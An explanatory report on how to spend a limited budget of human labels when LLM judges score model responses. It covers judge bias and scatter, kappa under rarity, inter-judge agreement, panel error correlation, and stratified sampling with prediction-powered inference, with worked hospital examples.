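# Allocating scarce human evaluation effort across model behaviours

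## The problem: many responses, few human labels

Allocating human evaluation effort means deciding which of a language model's responses people should read and score, when software can score all of them but there is only enough money for people to score a few. A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The organisations that build, buy or regulate these models want to know how often the replies are accurate, useful or harmful. One round of testing can produce tens of thousands of replies, and many of the prompts have no single correct answer to check against, so a person or a program has to read and judge each reply to them.

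Four terms recur in the literature. The *pool* is the full set of responses under evaluation, such as 10,000 replies that a hospital has collected from an assistant it is considering buying. A *region* is a part of the model's behaviour that someone wants to know about, such as the 1,500 replies in that pool that give advice on medicines. A *judge* is an automatic scorer, usually a second language model, that rates another model's responses; the hospital might prompt one to mark every reply from 0 to 10 for accuracy. A *human label*, which is what the evaluation budget pays for, is one person's or panel's recorded verdict on one response, such as a pharmacist's 6 out of 10 for a reply about ibuprofen.

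### Why evaluators use judges, and why people still check them

Before language-model judges, automatic metrics mostly counted how many words and phrases a response shared with a reference text, and they broke down when a good answer used different wording. A judge handles free text better and is cheap. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested judges on essays, biology answers and attempts to make a model misbehave. In several cases, a judge with one plain scoring guide was at least as accurate as nonexpert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human grades came from a small pilot.

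Official guidance accepts automated judges for similar reasons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a body of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) says that automated evaluation can be applied at scale and consistently across models. It also tells evaluators to validate automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the scorer for bias. It warns that a team that has decided to automate may drift towards measuring qualities that a machine can score easily instead of the quality it cared about.

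The known faults of judges explain the caution. Dev and colleagues list a preference for their own writing, sensitivity to the order of responses, and poor correlation with experts in specialised fields. For some work, evaluators do not yet trust judges to produce the main result. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real professional tasks, relies on head-to-head comparison by human experts because the tasks are hard to grade automatically, and offers an automated grader only as an experiment.

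A common compromise is to collect expert ratings on whatever responses are at hand, measure how well the judge agrees with them, and let the judge work alone if agreement passes some threshold. Kim (2026) objects in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that high agreement does not establish that the judge and the experts are rating the same thing. Agreement also varies with what people are rating. In one study of empathic communication, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Evaluators also seldom justify the size of their validation sample, and they discard the human labels once validation is over. Kim would keep the human verdict as the quantity to be estimated and use the judge's scores to get more out of a limited number of human labels. Choosing which responses people read then becomes a design problem.

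### What human labels cost

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) report the cost of human evaluation in unusual detail in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*. They gathered 42,230 responses from five language models to people seeking mental-health support. In the main phase, reviewers with graduate training in clinical psychology scored 4,100 responses, a little under a tenth of that number. The human evaluation took 218 hours, cost $10,528 and produced 5,324 judgments. About $4,000 paid for the coding manual, expert calibration and reviewer training. The main phase cost $6,528, or roughly $1.60 a response. At the same rates, scoring the full set would have cost about $67,000 and taken about 1,700 hours of reading.

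Labels from other professions cost more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgments from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks and valued their time at about $48,500, or close to $16 a judgment. This cost is imputed, since many of the lawyers were unpaid. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist, and at $500 a five-minute label would cost nearly $42. The paper studies how to measure the reliability of automated judges, and it notes that evaluators adopt these judges to save human labels but then need human labels to find out whether the judges are any good.

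The resulting imbalance can be extreme. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write long research reports, an automated judge carried out 2,304 report evaluations for $629.11, about 27 cents each. The human check covered 12 reports but still required 3,695 decisions, because annotators had to judge each report separately against many criteria. Ten annotators with PhD-level training did this work. Two people labelled each decision independently, and a third settled disagreements.

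The price gap between human and model labels shrinks when the text is short and the readers need no special training. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of ways to label opinions in text, reports that crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example annotated by three people, against an estimated $0.36 for one expensive commercial model. A model on the researchers' own hardware would have cost a quarter of a cent at most. For hate-speech comments on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts a human label at $0.083 and a label from the model GPT-5.2 at $0.001. Neither study concerns responses written by language models, but both suggest comparing the two costs before designing anything elaborate. If the model judge costs nearly as much per response as a person, the evaluator may do better to spend the whole budget on people.

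### Bias and scatter

The number of labels an evaluator needs depends more on the kind of errors the judge makes than on their size. The basic quantity is the *residual*, the human label minus the judge's score for the same response. If the pharmacist gives a reply 6 and the judge gives it 8, the residual is −2.

Suppose the hospital's judge gives every reply exactly one point more than a pharmacist would, so every residual is −1. This constant error is called *bias*. The hospital can see the gap from the first label, and a handful more make it credible that the gap is constant. It can then subtract one point from the judge's average over all 10,000 replies, turning 7.4 into 6.4, after which further labels add almost no information.

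Now suppose that the judge is right on average but misses every reply by two points, half of them too high and half too low, with no visible pattern. This is *scatter*. The errors cancel over the pool, but the hospital can learn that only from labels. With four labels, there is one chance in eight that all four residuals have the same sign, and the hospital would then wrongly shift an accurate average by two points. The typical error of such a correction is about the standard deviation of the residuals (their typical distance from their own average, here 2) divided by the square root of the number of labels. That gives 1 point with four labels, 0.2 with a hundred and 0.1 with four hundred, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

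Real judges have both bias and scatter, and scatter increases the number of labels needed to measure the bias. Whether an error looks like bias or scatter also depends on which responses are averaged together. Suppose a judge is one point too generous on advice about medicines and one point too harsh on refusals. Within each region, the error is a constant bias. If the two regions are mixed in equal parts, the residuals of +1 and −1 look like scatter. Sorting the responses by region reveals the two biases, and a few labels in each region can then correct them. This is much of the reason for grouping responses.

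Kim calculates how far scatter limits the saving from a judge. Without a judge, a study might need 200 human labels to reach the desired precision. If the judge's scores account for 70 per cent of the variance in the human labels (variance is the square of the standard deviation), a pool of 2,000 judged responses reduces that number to 65. Enlarging the pool further helps less and less, and the number never falls below 60, which is the unexplained 30 per cent of 200. If the judge explains only 10 per cent, the minimum is 180. Scatter sets this minimum because the percentage is a squared correlation, which a constant lean doesn't change. The weak point is that the evaluator has to estimate the percentage from an early batch of labels. If that batch overstates it, the study will collect too few labels and miss its target precision.

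Statisticians compare designs by their *mean-squared error* (MSE), the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated sampling. In the first example, a hospital that never corrected its judge would be off by one point every time, for an MSE of 1; in the second, a correction from 100 labels has an MSE of about 0.04. MSE equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. This bias is that of the whole procedure, so an estimate that uses a judge with a large lean can still be unbiased once human labels have corrected for the lean.

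An estimate can have a low MSE even when its confidence intervals contain the true value less often than stated. *Coverage* is how often they do contain it. If a hospital's 95% intervals contained the true average in only 90 of 100 repetitions, their coverage would be 90%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports low coverage in a study of 19 question-answering systems. Using early labels to decide where to collect later ones lowered the MSE for 17 of the 19 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time.

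### Three decisions

An evaluator with a pool of judge-scored responses and a fixed label budget has to decide how to group the responses, how many human labels to give each group, and how to combine those labels with the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues vary these choices one at a time so they can tell which change helped.

Responses can be grouped by topic, type of task, kind of behaviour or the judge's score. Liu and colleagues, for instance, divide each natural group, such as a task category, into ten bins of responses with similar scores. The simplest groupings put each response in exactly one group, but some responses fit more than one. For example, a reply that declines to recommend a dose is both medical advice and a refusal.

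The number of labels assigned to a group is its *quota*. Quotas in proportion to group size are the natural starting point, but there is a case for giving more labels to groups where the verdicts are harder to predict. The evaluator does not know in advance which groups those are, and finding out takes a pilot round of labelling, which uses up some of the available labels.

Combining the results starts with weights. Suppose that 8,000 replies in the pool are general questions and 2,000 concern medicines, and that the hospital buys 100 labels in each group, with human averages of 8 and 5. The plain average of all 200 labels is 6.5, which is wrong for the pool because medicines make up half the sample and only a fifth of the replies. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 7.4. The judge's scores can then adjust the human average within a group:

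estimate = human average in the sample + *b* × (judge's average over the whole group − judge's average in the sample)

Suppose the sampled replies average 6.5 from human raters and 7.9 from the judge, while the judge's average over the whole group is 7.4. By chance, the judge rated the sampled replies higher than the group as a whole, so the human average is probably a little high too. Setting *b* to 0 ignores this and leaves the estimate at 6.5. Setting *b* to 1 gives 6.0, which is the judge's group average plus the average residual of −1.4. This full correction is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which estimates a human average from judge scores on the whole pool and corrects it with residuals from a labelled sample. Later versions choose *b* from the data, which adds some noise when labels are few.

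The decisions interact. If each group already consists of responses with similar judge scores, the average score in a group's sample will be close to the average for the whole group, so the correction will change the estimate little.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Agreement studies compare judge scors with human labels for the same responses. They measure how large the actual residuals are and in which regions they occur. Each result applies to a particular judge, prompt and set of readers, and changing the judge model can change it. An agreement figure alone doesn't determine how many labels to buy, but it can be an input to that calculation.

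Given the size of each group and how much the labels vary within it, sampling theory gives the error of a design and the allocation of labels that minimises it. But the evaluator has to estimate that variation. If the estimates come from only a few dozen labels, the resulting allocation can do worse than dividing the labels equally among the groups, and mathematics alone can't determine how often that happens in practice.

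Replay experiments address that gap by using an archive in which every response already has a human label. The experimenter hides the labels and reveals only those that a method selects. Because the experimenter knows the full human average, they can repeat the draw many times and measure MSE and coverage directly, counting the labels used in any pilot. The supply of such archives limits these experiments. Liu and colleagues worked with three sets of 648 to 2,870 human preference verdicts and with 1,000 answers from each of their 19 systems, much smaller pools than the 42,230 responses in the counselling study.

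All of this evidence depends on treating the human labels as correct. Kim states this assumption and adds that the reliability of human ratings is uncertain in many clinical settings. After two rounds of calibration, the reviewers whom Badawi and colleagues retained gave matching scores only 75.6 per cent of the time on average.

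## How judge reliability differs between behaviours

Human labels are most useful for behaviours where a judge's score poorly predicts people's verdicts, so an evaluator needs to know which behaviours those are. Several studies have measured judges one behaviour at a time, but their results vary widely and they measure different things. Some test whether a judge repeats its own verdict when it scores a response again, some whether different judges agree with each other, and some whether a judge agrees with people. Only a comparison with people yields residuals, but it is the most expensive of these tests, and much of the evidence on individual behaviours lacks one.

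### Kappa and rare behaviours

Researchers usually report agreement as a *kappa*, which discounts the matches that two raters would reach by luck. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a rating scale, *weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses, so a 4 against a 5 lowers the score less than a 1 against a 5. *Fleiss' kappa* and *Krippendorff's alpha* also work for more than two raters and have roughly the same interpretation.

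Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose the hospital's judge flags 90 per cent of the replies that show a behaviour and 5 per cent of those that don't. If half of the 10,000 replies tell the patient to see a doctor, the judge and the pharmacist agree on 92.5 per cent of replies. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so kappa is 0.85.

If only 100 replies show a behaviour, such as recommending a dangerous dose, a judge with the same error rates finds 90 of them and also flags 495 harmless replies. Agreement rises to 95 per cent, because nearly all the replies are harmless and the judge passes most of them. But chance agreement is now 93 per cent, so kappa falls to 0.25. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the pharmacist 99 per cent of the time and have a kappa of 0.

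When a behaviour is rare, a useless judge can have very high raw agreement. That judge's kappa will be low, but a judge with the same error rates on every behaviour will also have a much lower kappa on rare behaviours than on common ones. Comparing kappas between behaviours therefore means little unless we know how common each behaviour is.

### Agreement with people

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared language models with people as judges of 21 dimensions of empathy. They used 200 text conversations from four datasets, in which one party describes a personal problem and the other offers support. Each dataset had its own set of rating questions. Three experts and three language models each gave 1,050 ratings, and crowdworkers gave 2,844 in total.

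Weighted kappa between one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median expert rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 dimensions, with a median of 0.60. Between pairs of experts, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Northwestern University announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026). "Generally reliable" is fair for the median but describes the lowest dimensions poorly.

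Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. The judge tended to agree with experts more on dimensions where experts agreed with each other. The correlation between expert–expert kappa and expert–judge kappa was 0.67 across dimensions, so expert disagreement accounts for a little under half of the variation in how well the judge did. The corresponding correlation for crowdworkers was only 0.17. An evaluator could use expert agreement to predict roughly where a judge will struggle.

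These results apply only partly to the allocation problem. The 21 dimensions are questions that raters answered about whole conversations, whereas a region is a set of responses. A low kappa on one dimension suggests which question people should answer, but not which conversations they should read. The dimensions also overlap. In one framework, experts' answers to eight of the nine questions were largely predictable from their other answers, so a range over 21 dimensions describes fewer than 21 separate behaviours. People wrote the supportive replies in all four datasets, and the same judge might do better or worse on replies written by a language model.

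Different judges can also have different weaknesses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench's labels record which of two chat replies people preferred, while JudgeBench's record which answer is objectively correct, in subjects including mathematics and coding. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.465, but one of the lowest on JudgeBench, at 0.283. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa was 0.489 on MT-Bench and 0.875 on JudgeBench. An evaluator who picks a judge for its agreement with people's preferences may therefore get a poor judge of factual correctness.

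Norman and colleagues also warn against relying on raw agreement. On MT-Bench, their judges matched the human verdict on 79 to 85 per cent of pairs, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, because the match rate leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first reply, second reply, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and an 85 per cent match would give a kappa of about 0.78.

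### Agreement between judges

Studies that compare judges only with one another can cover more behaviours, because they need no human labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges GPT-4o-mini's replies to two sets of requests. One set of 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The other set of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar overt harms. Every judge answered yes or no on six criteria for each reply. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English replies, with raw agreement in brackets.

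| Criterion | Advice and automated decisions | Overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Safety | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The first two rows show how rarity affects alpha in real data. Judges agreed on helpfulness about 90 per cent of the time in both sets, but alpha was four times as high for overt harms as for advice. These figures imply that about two thirds of the helpfulness verdicts on overt harms went the same way, compared with about 94 per cent on advice, so judges of advice had few chances to show that they could tell a helpful reply from an unhelpful one. Refusals were so rare in the advice set that 99.8 per cent agreement produced an alpha of only 0.40.

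The judges disagreed about whether the advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these replies unsafe because, by its standard, a language model should not give such advice in a regulated field. The other five judges passed most of them. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which verdicts were closer to people's. If people shared Haiku's standard, the other five judges would all be biased in the same direction, and a few labels could reveal this.

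Reliability also varied by language. For overt harms, alpha on safety fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, though the translations came from Google Translate and may have changed some replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi, and found that the judge was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting missing warnings. It passed one English reply that lacked a warning but marked the Hindi translation unsafe for the same omission.

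Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, report agreement on a longer list of behaviours. They work on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and use judges to classify what users do in reply to it, such as agreeing, complaining or reporting an insight. To check the classifier, they had four small models from different companies label 22 behaviours in the same 5,000 simulated exchanges. Fleiss' kappa sorted the behaviours into three tiers:

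- Eight behaviours had a kappa of 0.43 or more, which Zhu and colleagues consider usable.
- Ten had a kappa between 0.24 and 0.40. They trust these labels to show whether a behaviour rose or fell, but not by how much.
- Four had a kappa of 0.17 or less, and they would disregard these labels.

The judges agreed most on how users treated the assistant and least on signs of therapeutic progress, which the company most wants to promote. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to noisy labels. Rarity may also contribute, since kappa alone can't distinguish a vague category from an uncommon one. The judges found users agreeing with the assistant in 13.5 per cent of simulated exchanges, gaining an insight in 3.7 per cent, and seeing a thought as just a thought in 1.2 per cent.

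Judges can have large biases even when kappa is usable. Users' agreement with the assistant is in the top tier, but one judge found it in 8.5 per cent of exchanges and another in 22.2 per cent, so an estimate of how often users agree depends heavily on the judge. The judges' estimates of change were much closer. When Zhu and colleagues selected the chatbot's replies to win agreement, every judge recorded a rise of 7.3 to 9.2 percentage points.

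High agreement between judges does not establish that they agree with people. Alpha among the three language models was at least 0.51 on all 21 of Kumar and colleagues' dimensions, but on one of them Gemini 2.5 Pro's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.17. Alpha and weighted kappa are different coefficients, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Disagreement between judges is more informative, because judges that give opposite verdicts on a response can't all match the human label.

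### A judge's agreement with itself

The easiest test of a judge's reliability is to run it repeatedly on the same material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks in ten categories. The *flip rate*, the share of runs that went against the judge's majority verdict, averaged 13.6 per cent, but most of the flips came from about half of the tasks.

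The two judges were unstable on different kinds of task. On coding, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 39 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini had one of 22 per cent. On reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini was less stable, with a flip rate of 32 per cent compared with 11 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. On ethics, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27 per cent. Both had flip rates below 5 per cent on knowledge and role-play.

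These percentages are weak evidence about any one category. Each category had only two to four tasks, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, so most were close calls, and shuffled the order of the two responses between runs. Some flips therefore reflect a preference for whichever response came first or second. The study does show that an evaluator can't safely assume two judges are unreliable in the same categories, even if both judges come from the same company.

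Repeating the judge's runs and taking a majority vote can remove some of this scatter before anyone pays for a human label. In Yagubyan's data, the majority over 11 runs matched the majority over all 50 with 95 per cent probability on average, though unstable tasks needed many more runs. Making the models always choose their most likely wording also cut the flip rates, to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. Both methods help identify the judge's usual verdict, but people may still disagree with it.

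Norman and colleagues reran each pair of responses three to five times and calculated alpha between the runs, a measure called *test–retest reliability*. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992. It also had the strongest preference for one position, and swapping the order of the responses changed 18.9 per cent of its verdicts. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.406, which put it 18th of 21. DeepSeek V3.2 was less consistent, at 0.916, but agreed with people better, with a kappa of 0.486.

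The contrast is sharper on JudgeBench, where Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same test–retest reliability (0.979 and 0.974) but very different agreement with the correct answers (kappas of 0.289 and 0.875). Measuring consistency alone would not have revealed this difference.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested a different kind of consistency by changing the wording of a reply. GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent across all six languages, but it gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict, so it couldn't separate safe advice from unsafe advice. In another test, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each reply in ten ways, and several judges changed their verdicts. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because the instructions asked for stronger and weaker endorsements, and a person might well find a cautious recommendation safer than an enthusiastic one.

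Poor self-agreement is a useful warning, because a judge that contradicts itself on half of a set of responses must also disagree with people on many of them. But a judge that is consistent with itself may still disagree with people.

### Shared errors in panels

Some evaluators average the verdicts of several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. How far this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then a panel of *k* judges is worth

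effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.48, 32 judges provide only about as much information as two judges with uncorrelated errors, rather than the full 32 they would count as at ρ = 0. Adding more judges could not raise that figure above 2.1.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 language models on three language-inference tasks, in which a reader decides, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Based on whether each model matched the accepted answer, the panels were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

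Li and colleagues also used a measure that allows for human disagreement. The test items have labels from many people, so they could estimate how many randomly chosen people it would take to reproduce the full spread of human answers as closely as the panel did. The panel was equivalent to 2.3 people on one task, 3.8 on another and 3.4 on the third. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

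The choice of judges helped slightly more than the number of judges. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members in panels of five or seven. They removed individually strong judges whose errors duplicated those of other members and added weaker ones that made different errors. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the diversity of their errors rose by 25 to 56 per cent.

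Language inference is a narrower task than judging free-form replies, and the correlation between judges may differ on other tasks. But the formula shows why a panel of judges can't replace human labels. Averaging removes the errors particular to each judge but leaves the errors they all make. An evaluator who has people review only the responses that judges disagree on will also miss those shared errors.

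### Human disagreement as a ceiling

When people disagree about a response, no judge can match all of them. Li and colleagues give the example of an item on which 60 per cent of people choose one label, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent a third. A judge that picks the most popular label matches a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, and no other label does better.

Two randomly chosen people would match each other on that item only 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Human agreement is therefore not itself the ceiling, though evaluators often treat it as one. A judge that captures the prevailing opinion can agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. For numerical scores, if two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 because each adds independent scatter to a shared opinion, a judge that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation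 of 0.71 with each of them. (The limit is the square root of the correlation between people.)

Kumar and colleagues report median agreement of 0.60 for the judge and 0.58 for the experts. They compared the judge with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert, but compared the experts with one another individually. The judge had the easier comparison, so its slightly higher figure doesn't show that it is better than an expert.

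A ceiling on agreement may also explain why Norman and colleagues' 21 judges scored so similarly on MT-Bench, where people recorded preferences. The highest and lowest kappas were only 0.135 apart, against 0.604 on JudgeBench, whose questions have correct answers. Yagubyan cites 81 per cent agreement among MT-Bench's human raters, close to the judges' 79 to 85 per cent. If people's preferences vary that much, better judges have little room to score higher.

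Human disagreement increases the number of labels an evaluator needs, because it is part of the residual. Suppose that pharmacists' scores for a group of replies scatter around their shared opinion with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the judge's errors around that opinion have a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent, the variance of the residuals is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. A perfect judge would reduce it to 2.25, and the evaluator would need 31 per cent fewer labels. Only a change to the human ratings, such as a clearer rating guide or several readers per reply, could reduce it further. Kumar and colleagues found the least agreement where the question was vague or asked raters to guess at intentions, so rewriting the question may sometimes be the easier remedy. An average kappa doesn't separate judge error from human disagreement, and separating them for individual responses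 takes other methods.

The standard a judge is measured against also depends on who the human raters are. Crowdworkers' ratings of empathy followed a different pattern from experts', so a judge could agree well with one group and poorly with the other. Using crowdworkers because their labels are cheaper would therefore change that standard.

### Why agreement does not give the number of labels

The hospital's two behaviours show that kappa can be a misleading guide to quotas. Suppose the hospital draws replies at random, has a pharmacist label them, and adds the average residual to the judge's average. To estimate each behaviour's rate to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 114 labels for advice to see a doctor, where kappa is 0.85, but only about 74 for dangerous doses, where kappa is 0.25. A rule that gave more labels to the behaviour with the lower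 kappa would favour dangerous doses, which need fewer.

A margin of five points is useless for a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of replies. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take more than 4,000 labels with the same method. The hospital could cut that to about 1,300 by ignoring the judge and averaging the pharmacist's labels. Although the judge finds nine in ten of the dangerous replies, its 495 false alarms add more scatter to the estimate than its 90 correct flags remove. Kappa does not reflect the margin the evaluator wants or the weight the estimate gives to the judge.

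If the judge scores every reply in a region too high or too low by the same amount, its weighted kappa with people falls, but a handful of human labels can correct the error. A region with a respectable kappa but residuals that vary widely from reply to reply would need far more labels for the same precision. A regional average can also hide a cluster of similar replies on which the judge is much worse than usual.

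The standard deviation of the residuals in each region is more useful for planning than kappa, and evaluators can calculate it from the same paired human and judge scores. The evaluator still has to decide how precise each estimate should be and, if the aim is an average over the whole pool, account for each region's share of the pool.

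## Sampling theory for separate groups

Sampling theory can set a quota for each region from its share of the pool and its residual standard deviation. The simplest version assumes hard groups, or *strata*, where every response belongs to exactly one region. It also assumes that the evaluator wants a single average over the whole pool; other aims lead to different quotas.

Suppose the hospital has a new pool of 10,000 replies, made up of 6,000 factual answers, 3,000 replies giving medical advice and 1,000 crisis conversations. Trained staff can score replies from 1 to 5, and the hospital can pay for 300 of these scores. It wants to know what the average score would be if staff scored every reply in the pool.

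### The stratified mean and its variance

Let W be a region's share of the pool (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), n the number of labels it receives, and σ the standard deviation of the human scores in it. The hospital draws replies at random within each region, averages their scores, and weights each average by the region's share:

estimate = sum over regions of W × (average human score in the region's sample)

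If the three averages are 4.4, 3.6 and 3.2, the estimate is 4.04. Statisticians call this estimate the *stratified mean*. It is unbiased for any quotas that give every region at least one label.

The quotas do affect its variance, which takes three steps to derive. The average of n randomly drawn scores has a variance of σ²/n. Multiplying that average by W multiplies its variance by W². And because the draws in one region have no influence on the draws in another, the variances add:

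variance = sum over regions of W²σ²/n

This formula leaves out the finite-pool correction, which multiplies each region's term by the fraction of its replies that nobody has labelled. With 300 labels in a pool of 10,000, the correction would lower the variance by only about 3 per cent.

Suppose for now that the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 in every region. Proportional quotas of 180 factual answers, 90 pieces of medical advice and 30 crisis conversations then give the estimated average a variance of 0.0012. The standard error is the square root, 0.035, so the hospital would know its average to within about 0.07 points with 95 per cent confidence.

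### Neyman allocation

One more label in a region lowers that region's term by about W²σ²/n². If this reduction is larger for medical advice than for factual answers, the hospital can improve the estimate for free by moving a label from factual answers to medical advice. It runs out of useful moves when W²σ²/n² is equal in all regions. Wσ/n is then equal too, so each quota is proportional to Wσ:

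quota = total labels × Wσ / (sum of Wσ over all regions)

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this solution in 1934. Substituting these quotas into the variance formula gives the lowest variance any quotas can reach, (sum of Wσ)² / total labels.

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) notes that rounding each quota to the nearest integer may not be exactly optimal, and that the rounded quotas may not add up to the budget. Rounding matters little with hundreds of labels. A small, variable region can also receive a quota larger than the region itself. The evaluator then labels all of it and divides the remaining labels among the other regions by the same formula.

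When σ is the same everywhere, it cancels from the formula and Neyman allocation becomes proportional allocation. With human scores alone, the hospital therefore has no reason to depart from 180/90/30.

### Adding the judge's scores

The hospital's judge has scored all 10,000 replies, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) can correct the judge separately in each region. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory of combining PPI with stratification in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. In PPI's basic form, the estimate for a region is the judge's average over all its replies plus the average residual in the sample. The hospital knows the judge's average exactly, so all the sampling error comes from the average residual, which is an ordinary average of n randomly drawn numbers. The derivation therefore still holds, except that σ is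 now the standard deviation of the residuals instead of the human scores.

Suppose the judge makes these errors:

- On factual answers, it matches the human score 96 per cent of the time, and is one point too high on 2 per cent of replies and one point too low on 2 per cent.
- On medical advice, it is one point too high on half of the replies and matches people on the other half.
- In crisis conversations, it is one point too low on a fifth of the replies and matches people on the rest.

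| Region | Share (W) | Judge's average | Average residual | Residual SD (σ) | Wσ | Proportional quota | Neyman quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 180 | 116 |
| Medical advice | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 90 | 145 |
| Crisis conversations | 0.1 | 3.0 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 30 | 39 |

The judge's scores alone give a pool average of 4.17, and the correction lowers it to 4.04. With proportional quotas, the variance falls from 0.0012 to 0.000383. The hospital would need about 940 human labels to match that variance without a judge.

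Proportional quotas are no longer the best, because an extra label on medical advice now lowers the variance about six times as much as an extra label on factual answers. Neyman quotas reduce the variance by a further 16 per cent, to 0.000320, but narrow the 95 per cent margin of error only from 0.038 to 0.035 points. The human scores vary equally in all three regions, so unequal quotas help only because the judge is more reliable in some regions than in others.

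A constant judge bias does not increase σ. If the judge had rated every piece of medical advice exactly half a point too high, the average residual would still be −0.5, but σ would be zero and a few labels would be enough. In the example, the average error is the same because the judge rated half the replies a full point too high, and medical advice takes almost half the budget.

These variances measure how precisely the hospital knows the average human score of these 10,000 replies. If it treats the replies as a random sample of everything the assistant will write, it has to add about 0.00006 to each variance, which is the variance of human scores across the pool divided by 10,000. Labelling the whole pool would not remove this added variance.

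Basic PPI can do harm when the judge is poor, as it did for dangerous doses, where ignoring the judge cut the labels needed from more than 4,000 to about 1,300. The remedy is to choose the factor *b* separately in each region instead of setting it to 1. If the judge has scored the whole region, the best *b* is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. It leaves a standard deviation of

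σ = (standard deviation of human scores) × √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores in that region. If the judge is useless there, *b* is zero and the hospital falls back on its human labels. For dangerous doses, the best *b* is about 0.15, and it would reduce the 1,300 labels to slightly under 1,200.

### When labels cost different amounts

Neyman's formula assumes that every label costs the same. Suppose the hospital pays $5 for a score on a factual answer but $20 for medical advice or a crisis conversation, which need a specialist, and has $3,000 to spend. It should now compare the reduction in variance per dollar, W²σ²/(n²c), where c is the cost of a label. Equalising this across the regions gives

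quota proportional to Wσ/√c

The best quotas are 144 factual answers, 90 pieces of medical advice and 24 crisis conversations, which cost $720, $1,800 and $480 respectively. Because of the square root, a fourfold difference in price only doubles the number of factual labels relative to the others.

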